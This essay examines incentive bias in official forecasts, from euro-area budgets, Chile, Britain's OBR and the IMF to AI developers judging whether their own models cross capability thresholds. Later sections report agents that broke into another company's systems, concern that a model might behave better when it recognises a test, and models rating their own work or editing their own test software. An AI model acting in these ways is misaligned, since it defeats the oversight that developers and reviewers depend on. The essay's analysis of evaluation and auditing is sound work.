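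Neither the crisis nor bad data can explain why the forecasts stop at the 3% limit, since bad data would produce errors on both sides of it. But an official budget forecast is partly a plan, and a government that sincerely intends to meet the limit will forecast that it will.

Euro-area governments already over the 3% deficit limit were especially optimistic. Their forecasts were more optimistic than those of European governments outside the euro with deficits above 3%, by about 1.8% of GDP one year ahead and over 2% two years ahead. The 3% line itself may not explain the difference, because the separate effect of crossing it was no longer statistically significant when Frankel and Schreger also allowed the size of the deficit to matter more inside the euro area than outside it.

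Frankel also looked at countries in the five years before they joined the euro. Their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but their budget forecasts were not. He suggests this was because admission depended on the deficits they actually reported, so a flattering budget forecast would have gained them nothing. Once a country had joined, the main threat was a fine, which would have added to the deficit.

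### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government depends heavily on revenue from copper, whose price varies a lot. Since 2000 it has followed a rule based on the budget balance it would have if output and the copper price were at their long-run levels. If copper sells for $4 a pound and its long-run price is estimated at $3, the government has to save the revenue from the extra dollar. A finance minister who could set the long-run price estimate at $4 would be free to spend that revenue.

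Each year, two panels of outside experts make the estimates instead of the minister. One estimates how far output is from its long-run trend, and the other estimates the long-run copper price. Elected politicians still decide on taxes and how to divide up the spending.

Chile saved most of its extra revenue when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008. The government became very unpopular for refusing to spend the money, then used it to soften the recession of 2009. Frankel gives the panels much of the credit, along with individual leaders. He also points out that Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and by 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance.

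Those averages are weaker evidence for the panels than they seem. They cover 1977 to 2009, but the panels did not exist for the first 23 of those 33 years, so Chile's forecasters may have been cautious even without them. The forecasts also weren't especially accurate, since their average error of 1.4% of GDP was seven times as large as the average for all 33 countries, though in the opposite direction. The better evidence is that Chile saved during the boom, when many richer countries with optimistic forecasts did not.

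### Making, endorsing or commenting

A fiscal council is a public body, separate from the finance ministry, that examines the government's budget plans. Its influence over the forecast depends on its powers. If it makes the official forecast, the ministry has no forecast of its own to bias.

A council may instead have to endorse the ministry's forecast before the government can use it. Suppose the council and the ministry both expect growth of 1.5%, but the council will accept anything between 1% and 2% as reasonable. The ministry can then submit 2% and gain a little over £2 billion of spending in the £1,000 billion economy. American military services had similar leeway in their cost estimates when officials normally ignored differences of less than 10% from the independent estimates.

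A council that can only comment on the government's forecasts relies on embarrassment to influence them. Austria's arrangement was slightly stronger because the government had to publicly justify any departure from an independent research institute's forecasts.

Frankel and Schreger wanted to test the effect of forcing governments to use an independent forecast, but no European Union country then legally required its government to use one. They could only compare countries where an independent budget forecast was published alongside the government's with countries where none was. Their results therefore can't be used to rank the three arrangements, and are most relevant to councils that comment on the government's forecast.

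In the euro area, governments with an independent budget council made less optimistic forecasts than those without one. Frankel and Schreger put the reduction in optimism at over 2% of GDP, but that figure is the difference between the councils' apparent effect inside the euro area and outside it. Outside it, governments with a council were about 1% of GDP more optimistic than those without, though this result was statistically weak. Combining the two figures gives a euro-area reduction of about 1.3% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 1.5% for two years ahead. For euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit, the reductions were 2.7% and 2.8%, respectively.

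These comparisons cover only 15 countries, and governments choose whether to have a council. Suppose careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.5% of GDP and careless ones by 2%, and only the careful ones set up councils. Countries with councils would then have a bias 1.5 points smaller, even if the councils did nothing. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge this problem. But governments may also create councils after their forecasts have lost credibility, which would make councils look less useful than they are.

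Private forecasters can provide some of the same check without a council. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up study of 31 countries, found that official forecasts were more optimistic than private ones, and that the gap helped predict the official error. A finance ministry's critics could therefore compare its forecasts with private ones to spot likely errors before the results come in.

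### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Comparing one country's forecasts before and after a change in who makes them avoids comparing careful governments with careless ones. Britain's government handed its official economic and budget forecasts to the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2013) says the aim was to convince people that the forecast reflected "dispassionate professional judgement rather than politically motivated wishful thinking".

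A forecaster can be unbiased and still inaccurate. Scheele's reviewers, for example, ordered about the right amount on average but were often far off in individual rounds. When the OBR reviewed its first 27 forecasts in 2023, it measured bias separately from accuracy because it had been created partly to prevent political interference.

The government later told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the review had found the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing typically more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. But the OBR reported that the pandemic had made its average errors larger than the Treasury's. Both can be true, because a few very large errors can raise the average without changing the typical error. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the Treasury never had to forecast through a shock of that size.

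The errors have also continued to lean in one direction. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) acknowledges a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. *Chancellors' responses to economic news*, by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, covers forecasts made by the Treasury until 2010 and by the OBR afterwards. It reports that since 1982–83, borrowing has been higher than the middle forecast for the year about three-quarters of the time.

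Moving the forecast to the OBR should bring the stake $s$ in the earlier formula, $o + bs$, close to zero. But the OBR has its own $o$, the error it makes with nothing at stake, which can be as large as the Treasury's.

#### Productivity

The clearest example is productivity, the amount the economy produces for each hour of work. Productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis, and the OBR kept forecasting a stronger recovery than Britain got. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), the OBR cut its forecast of annual productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points in November 2017, when it began to give more weight to the years since the crisis, and by another 0.1 points in March 2020.

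The OBR had no spending to protect, yet its errors ran in the same direction. This makes it riskier to infer from such a run that a forecaster has a stake in the result. Flyvbjerg argued that honest errors in project forecasts should average out near zero. The OBR's errors did not, perhaps because it sincerely expected a return to the old trend and was slow to give up that belief.

Small changes in this forecast matter a great deal to the chancellor, Britain's finance minister. The Resolution Foundation calculated that lowering annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would leave the public finances £14 billion worse off in 2029–30, the year the government had to meet its deficit rule. When a cut of about that size seemed likely in 2025, a former senior Labour adviser told The Guardian that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had "every right to be livid". The newspaper also reported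 that the OBR had for some years been more optimistic about productivity than many other independent forecasters.

The think tank IPPR argued against the cut in *Navigating in the fog*. It accepted that the OBR's forecast had often proved optimistic, but said that recent data matched the forecast and that the Bank of England had just raised its own. It also argued that a change with such severe consequences for the budget needed strong evidence. That requirement can itself create bias, because a forecaster who needs more evidence to lower a forecast than to raise it will keep it too high for longer after bad news.

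In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*. The table compares the earlier growth forecasts with the new figures from Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, previous forecast | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
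| GDP growth, November 2025 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Productivity growth, November 2025 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Together, the lower growth rates would make GDP in 2029 about 1.3% smaller than previously forecast. The OBR also raised its forecast for 2025 by half a point, which reduces the difference to about 0.8%.

When the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cut its forecast for UK growth, the government could not choose a more convenient figure, so it changed its policies. The margin by which it expected to meet its fiscal rule roughly doubled, according to *Early OBR reports downgrades UK growth outlook as fiscal headroom doubles* (Brusnahan, 2025). An independent forecast should work this way, whether or not the new figures prove right. The OBR changed its forecast little in March 2026, and it will take years of results to show whether the cut was too large, too small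 or about right.

Reeves responded to the lower forecasts by saying that the government had beaten the 2025 growth forecast and would "beat them again". A chancellor who treats the OBR's forecast as a target can gain from a low one because it is easier to beat, even though it leaves less to spend in the meantime.

#### What ministers still control

The OBR has to assume that the government will carry out its stated policies. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the financial year 2024–25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the £65 billion difference to higher spending. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and the government substantially increased departments' budgets in autumn 2024. Tax revenue was in line with the forecast.

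A government that can't influence the growth forecast can therefore still announce tight spending plans for later years and abandon them when those years arrive. Frankel describes how American politicians did something similar by passing tax cuts with false expiry dates. The dates forced the Congressional Budget Office to forecast a limited loss of revenue, even though the politicians openly promised to extend the cuts.

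*Budget 2025* (Bahl, 2025) explains that the OBR sends the British chancellor several confidential rounds of forecasts in the weeks before a Budget. Ministers need these figures to choose their policies, but they can also use them to work out exactly which promises will satisfy the rule.

### The International Monetary Fund as a forecaster

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is independent of the finance ministries it deals with, but it has its own stake in its economic forecasts for countries that want loans. A loan is easier to defend if the forecast shows the borrower recovering, and a hopeful forecast may persuade other lenders to join in. IMF staff also negotiate the forecast with the borrowing government.

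The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the IMF's management, examined 103 lending programmes from 2002 to 2011 in its 2014 paper *Forecasts in the Context of IMF-Supported Programs*. Growth forecasts in most of them were unbiased or too pessimistic. They were clearly too optimistic only in programmes that lent more than the IMF's normal limits. Those programmes made up less than 15% of the total number but more than 85% of the money.

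The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2014) welcomed the finding that forecasts were unbiased "in the majority of cases". That is true of the number of programmes, but most of the money went to programmes with biased forecasts.

The IMF's greater stake in its largest loans would explain this pattern, but so would the severity of the crises that led to them. Genberg and Martinez (2014), in *On the Accuracy and Efficiency of IMF Forecasts*, found that the IMF's general forecasts, which cover all countries, had no consistent bias overall but were too optimistic for countries in recession. The Evaluation Office also compared IMF and private forecasts for nine programmes and found that they were about equally accurate when the loans began. Private forecasters had no loan to justify, though some may have relied on the IMF's figures.

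The forecasts for government deficits are harder to explain by general optimism, because in the same large programmes the IMF overestimated both growth and deficits. The Evaluation Office points out that the deficit was a target and growth was not. A high deficit forecast made the target easier to meet, and if the government still missed it, a high growth forecast let it blame the weak economy when asking the IMF to waive the condition. The government therefore benefited from optimism about growth and pessimism about the deficit, the same combination found in the IMF's forecasts.

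Borrowers may also have cut spending to meet the deficit target, which would have made the forecasts look too pessimistic. They had a strong reason to meet it, like the managers Jensen described who cut research to reach their planned net income. Whether or not they did, deficits came out smaller than forecast, even though slower growth than forecast should have made them larger.

IMF staff revised their forecasts at the first review of a programme, usually about three months after it began. These revisions often reduced or even reversed the initial bias, while private forecasters were slower to revise their forecasts. The review process may have corrected the bias, but staff also had three more months of data and less reason to be optimistic, because the IMF had already approved the loan. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The correction also came too late to influence the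 original decision to lend.

The IMF was less thorough when it looked back at completed programmes. The Evaluation Office read 42 of these internal assessments, from 2006 to 2013, and found that only one used statistical tests of forecast accuracy. Many listed unexpected shocks that had caused forecast errors but did not examine whether staff had made similar errors before. The Evaluation Office called the analysis "somewhat pro forma". Borrowing governments commented on the forecasts in seven cases. Four complained that the IMF had been too optimistic about growth or revenue, and two that it had been too pessimistic.

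## AI capability thresholds: forecasts by the developers themselves

When an AI company predicts what its own models will be able to do, it usually also defines the ability, runs the tests and announces the result. That gives it more control than the IMF, which has a stake in the growth it forecasts for its borrowers but doesn't decide afterwards how fast they grew.

These predictions matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when told only the goal. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

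### Why "not crossed" contains a forecast

A developer tests a model on a particular day, but people then use it for months while the developer keeps improving it. A finding that the model is below a threshold is therefore useful only if it stays true until the next test.

Suppose a threshold is the ability to complete software tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and a company's best model can now complete 16-hour tasks. If that length doubles every $d$ months, the number of months until the company has a model at the threshold is

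$$t = d\log_2\frac{40}{16} \approx 1.3d$$

The company has about nine months before a model crosses the threshold if the doubling time is seven months, and just over five if it is four. It can truthfully say today that no model has crossed the threshold, but if its next report is due in six months, whether that will still be true by then depends on the doubling time.

A finished model can also become more capable without further training when people find better tools and instructions for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to speed up a piece of code. With an experimental set of tools, the model made the code 427 times faster, more than double its speedup with the usual tools. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and the model passed that mark only with the experimental tools.

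Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed about six times more computing power to reach the threshold, leaving a buffer for progress between tests. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. Its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. In 2024, Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

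### Where companies have to make forecasts

The European Union has the most explicit requirement for developers to forecast their own models' capabilities. It is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it must define tiers of model capability for each main risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For each of these risks, they must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

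The wording lets a company report very different dates from the same forecast. Suppose a company thinks it is equally likely to reach the next tier at any time in the next two years. It could report 12 months, by which time it has a 50% chance of having reached the tier, or about two and a half months, by which time the chance is 10%. A probability distribution would show the difference, but companies don't have to provide one. They may also use estimates produced jointly with other developers. If all the developers have the same reason to give a late date, averaging their estimates won't remove the bias.

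Forecasting an early date can create work for a company, because the code requires a company that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable to act before it proceeds, for example by adding safeguards or restricting release. Companies must also allow a safety margin for improvements after testing, and the code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one possible consideration in setting it. But the measure on timelines doesn't require companies to compare their old estimates with what happened. The EU's AI Office could make this comparison, because signatories must send it unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and every update. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for these frameworks with a section on estimated timelines.

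From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required staff to make informal forecasts whenever they tested a model thoroughly. They had to predict whether more training or better use of the model would improve the results before the next round of testing. Anthropic didn't require them to state probabilities or score the forecasts later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, kept capability thresholds and regular assessment. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A judgement that a risk is low must hold until the next report, so it still contains a forecast. Anthropic issued the fourth revision since then, version 3.4, in July 2026.

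The larger change in version 3.0 was to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic therefore loses less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, and has less reason to deny it. However, the admission also achieves less if the company can carry on with weaker safeguards than it recommends.

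### Reasons to forecast early and reasons to forecast late

A company that expects to build a powerful system soon can attract investors and ambitious staff, but it has to pay for safeguards, and perhaps delay a product, once it accepts that a model is dangerous. It therefore has a reason to give early dates for achievements and late dates for threats, even when both depend on the same ability. For example, OpenAI has made automated AI research a public goal, and Anthropic has made it a danger threshold.

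OpenAI has published some figures on how much a possible threshold crossing disrupts its work. In August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased model, after early tests suggested that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Researchers mostly moved their work to other models, where computing power for the same training rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

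Crossing a threshold can still be expensive, since delaying the company's best product may cost more than leaving computers idle. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. But a developer working on several models can lose less than you would expect from the restrictions on one of them.

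Developers have less incentive to deny that a model has crossed a capability threshold if they add safeguards before they have proof. Suppose the extra safeguards and delay would cost £50 million. If the company waits for proof, staff who find it will cost their employer £50 million. If the company instead adds the safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, it spends the money whatever later tests find, so the staff running those tests have less reason to hope for a particular result.

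The incentive remains, because someone still has to decide whether the company can rule out a threshold crossing and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A company that is cautious about the threshold can still be too generous in judging its safeguards.

### Biology and ChatGPT agent

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, meaning that they could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. It also described the safeguards and testing it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High.

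This forecast is hard to score, although it looks successful, because it came true through OpenAI's own decision to be cautious. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. The warning also came only about a month before the release, when OpenAI may already have had early results from the model.

The forecast was still useful as a warning. It gave people outside the company some notice, and OpenAI added the safeguards without waiting for proof. A company that wanted to avoid their cost could have argued, correctly, that the evidence was inconclusive. The episode can't show how well OpenAI predicts its models' capabilities, because nobody established whether this model had the predicted capability.

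### Astra and cybersecurity

OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August 2026 was also cautious. The company had concluded the night before, from several days of tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the evidence as preliminary.

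OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. As evidence, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

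OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have cited the word "many" to argue that Astra fell short. As in the theoretical models, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. However, the finding was not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because the Critical label also signals to customers and investors that the model is exceptionally capable.

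Neither statement forecast when a model would become Critical. By August Astra already existed, and OpenAI was estimating what it could do. OpenAI also gave no probability. If it had put the chance that Astra was Critical at 70%, its squared error would have been 0.09, compared with 0.64 if it had said 20%. "Cannot rule out" is consistent with both probabilities, so nobody can use it to judge how accurate OpenAI was.

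OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced that the company was releasing Astra as its first Critical model, 27 days after it first said Astra might be Critical and two days after it confirmed this. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime, but we can't attribute all of the delay to the threshold. Some of Astra's training had already stopped for two weeks because agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

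By 1 September, the decision that mattered most to OpenAI's business was whether the safeguards were adequate. In the document announcing the crossing, OpenAI judged that they were, and it supported this with its own tests. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in a set designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch such cases. OpenAI also decided how much of this risk was acceptable.

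### The automated research intern

OpenAI predicted when it would have an automated research assistant. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two deadlines in October 2025: an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline.

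OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" and can complete clearly specified tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for days. Whether a system meets this definition depends largely on how much direction it needs. OpenAI reports that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. One reading is that interns normally need this much help, but a stricter one is that a system that usually needs help with a day's work can't yet be trusted with a task lasting several days. An outside judge with a fixed test could have settled whether the system qualified.

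Fortune (2026) repeated OpenAI's figure that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent that works for 24 hours on a failed experiment adds three working days to the total. OpenAI also reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it warns that these figures are hard to interpret and that its computing power grew over the same period.

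OpenAI's success rates are closer to what the goal described, and they rose between January and July. An AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the rate a lot. For example, if agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the success rate is 71% without the uncertain tasks, but 50% if they are counted and all of them failed.

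The intern deadline was also a target, so OpenAI could devote staff and computing power to meeting it and then choose the measurements that showed it had. Jensen's company met its planned net income every year for similar reasons. The announcement may still be true. OpenAI published many of its methods and was open about their weaknesses, and its researchers clearly use agents far more than they did in January. But OpenAI set the deadline itself and announced success in the month it fell due, so the announcement is weak evidence that its forecast for March 2028 will also be right.

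### How Anthropic ruled out a research threshold

Anthropic had the opposite stake when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule this out. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

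In the survey, staff had to forecast whether better tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. For example, they doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

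That figure was slightly wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that the other 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

Checking only one kind of answer can bias the result even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that eight of the 16 people think replacement is likely and eight think it unlikely, and that two in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is still eight to eight. If Anthropic then questions only the eight who said "likely", it finds the two who said so by mistake and reports six, but it misses the two who said "unlikely" by mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 people to confirm their answers.

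METR thought the range of possible answers was a more serious problem. The lowest option was "less than 50%", so Anthropic would have reported the same result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also noted that staff read in the survey that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and that one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Either could have nudged people towards lower estimates.

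Anthropic improved its choice of respondents for this survey by including a wider range of staff. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. However, people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. The 16 respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Because of its earlier experiments, METR doubted that people can judge such effects accurately.

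METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had strongly pressed anyone to change their answer. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The forecast was probably right, but the survey was poor evidence for it because it couldn't distinguish 1% from 40%.

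Anthropic also had less reason to want a particular answer than it might seem. For a model above the threshold, its policy required a level of security that already applied to Opus 4.6 and a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Acknowledging that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have added little to what the company had to do, though it would still have been major news.

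#### When the threshold moves

In the same document, Anthropic also forecast "with high probability" that models could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold in the near future. Later that month, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

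The company may have had good reasons for the change, since whether a model can replace an entry-level employee is a vague question and the speed of progress may be a better measure of the real danger. But Anthropic no longer has to announce when a model crosses the old threshold, so it may never be clear whether its forecast was right.

Anthropic also changed a threshold in one of its biology tests. Experts used the model to help write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and assessors counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 mistakes on average, so the change didn't affect this result. A later model with an average of three would have triggered the warning under the old threshold but not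 under the new one.

#### When AI systems do the rating

A developer could instead regularly publish a measure such as the share of its research that its own models lead. This would suit forecasting better than a yes-or-no verdict, because others could extend the trend and later check their forecasts against new figures.

The result would depend on who did the rating. Suppose a company uses its own models as raters, and the share rises from 5% in one report to 25% in the next. The models may have overrated their own contribution both times. If the company switched to a newer model between reports, the whole increase could be due to the new model giving higher ratings to similar work. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the work from both periods without knowing which period it came from.

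AI systems already help with their own testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to find and fix faults in the software used to test it, sometimes under time pressure. The company didn't think this had created a significant risk, but warned that staff might come to accept changes they don't fully understand.

### Who signs off

Both companies have internal reviewers, but each company's chief executive has the final say. At Anthropic, specialist teams test the model and write a report on its capabilities. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

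The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it can approve or refuse the company's choice of reviewers. But the power to request a review doesn't let the trust replace the company's verdict with its own.

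OpenAI's main internal reviewer is its Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, this group examines the evidence and recommends whether to treat a model as having High or Critical capability, and whether its safeguards are adequate. The chief executive, or their appointee, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse them.

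These reviewers know far more about the models than most outsiders do, but the executives who can overrule them are also responsible for the company's income and competitive position. The Pentagon's independent cost estimators could be overruled too, since officials had to consider their figures but could fund a programme on lower ones. Researchers could at least compare the two sets of estimates years later. METR received Anthropic's internal review of its Risk Report in confidence, so the public can't tell from the published verdict how far the reviewers agreed with it.

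Another reason boards may be a weak check is that directors normally depend on executives for information. The boards that set bonus targets didn't correct for executives' influence even when they used outside forecasts. An AI company's board can overrule a finding of "not crossed" only if someone tells it that the finding is doubtful.

### No scored series of forecasts

No AI developer appears to have published a series of dated forecasts of when its models would cross capability thresholds, with the results scored afterwards. The four records are the nearest equivalent.

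| Statement | Time until the result | Probability given | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, June 2025 | About one month | None | OpenAI, as a precaution |
| Research intern, October 2025 | About 11 months | None | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three months | Below 50% | Nobody directly |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 25 days | None | OpenAI |

Anthropic publicly grades itself on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals introduced with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By April 2026 it had announced that two were complete: launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its safeguards. These goals are targets for the company's own work, so the grades don't measure how well it predicts what its models will be able to do.

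A useful forecasting record would take time to build. Suppose a developer gives each threshold crossing a 30% chance, but half of them happen. After 25 forecasts, the observed share would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, just small enough to make the 20-point gap fairly convincing. A company that made one forecast a year for each of five thresholds would need five years to reach 25, and probably longer to get equally strong evidence, because a single strong model can cross several thresholds at once, so the forecasts aren't independent. The company would also have to keep the thresholds the same or keep reporting results for the old ones. Embedded evaluators or forecasting panels could add forecasts and judge results, but they would have the same shortage of outcomes.

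Comparing what one company tells different audiences might reveal incentive bias sooner. If a company gives investors an early date for automated research and gives the AI Office a late one, optimism about the technology can't explain the difference, because both forecasts come from the same people with the same information. In the earlier formula, $o$ is the same for both forecasts and only the stake $s$ differs. The comparison would work only if both dates referred to the same ability and the same probability, which developers' current definitions rarely allow. OpenAI's goal was a research intern that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, while Anthropic's danger threshold required a model to replace a researcher completely. The goal was easier to reach than the threshold, as one would expect from the companies' stakes, but the two companies were describing different models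 seven months apart.

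## AI capability thresholds: review from outside the company

An outside reviewer gains less than the developer from a finding that a model is below a threshold. But the reviewer usually depends on the developer for access to the model and internal evidence, and for permission to publish.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only what a developer chooses to show can check its reasoning but may miss what it left out. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

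Reviewers also need time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

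A reviewer's income should not depend on pleasing the developer. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff.

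Finally, the reviewer has to be able to publish a disagreement, and someone has to act on it. Pentagon officials often did not act on independent cost estimates.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2025) first reviewed an Anthropic risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In 2026, METR reviewed two more reports, both on Opus 4.6. One covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own that could contribute to a catastrophe. The other covered automated research and relied on the survey of 16 staff.

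For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disagrees about how well Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was unsure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

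METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence, apart from the staff survey, of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and had made few testable predictions about long tasks. METR thought it was still possible to design tests that would set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and recommended using them instead of a survey.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, if possible in a form that others could test. Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's view of some points. For example, Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly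 less worried about that result and slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

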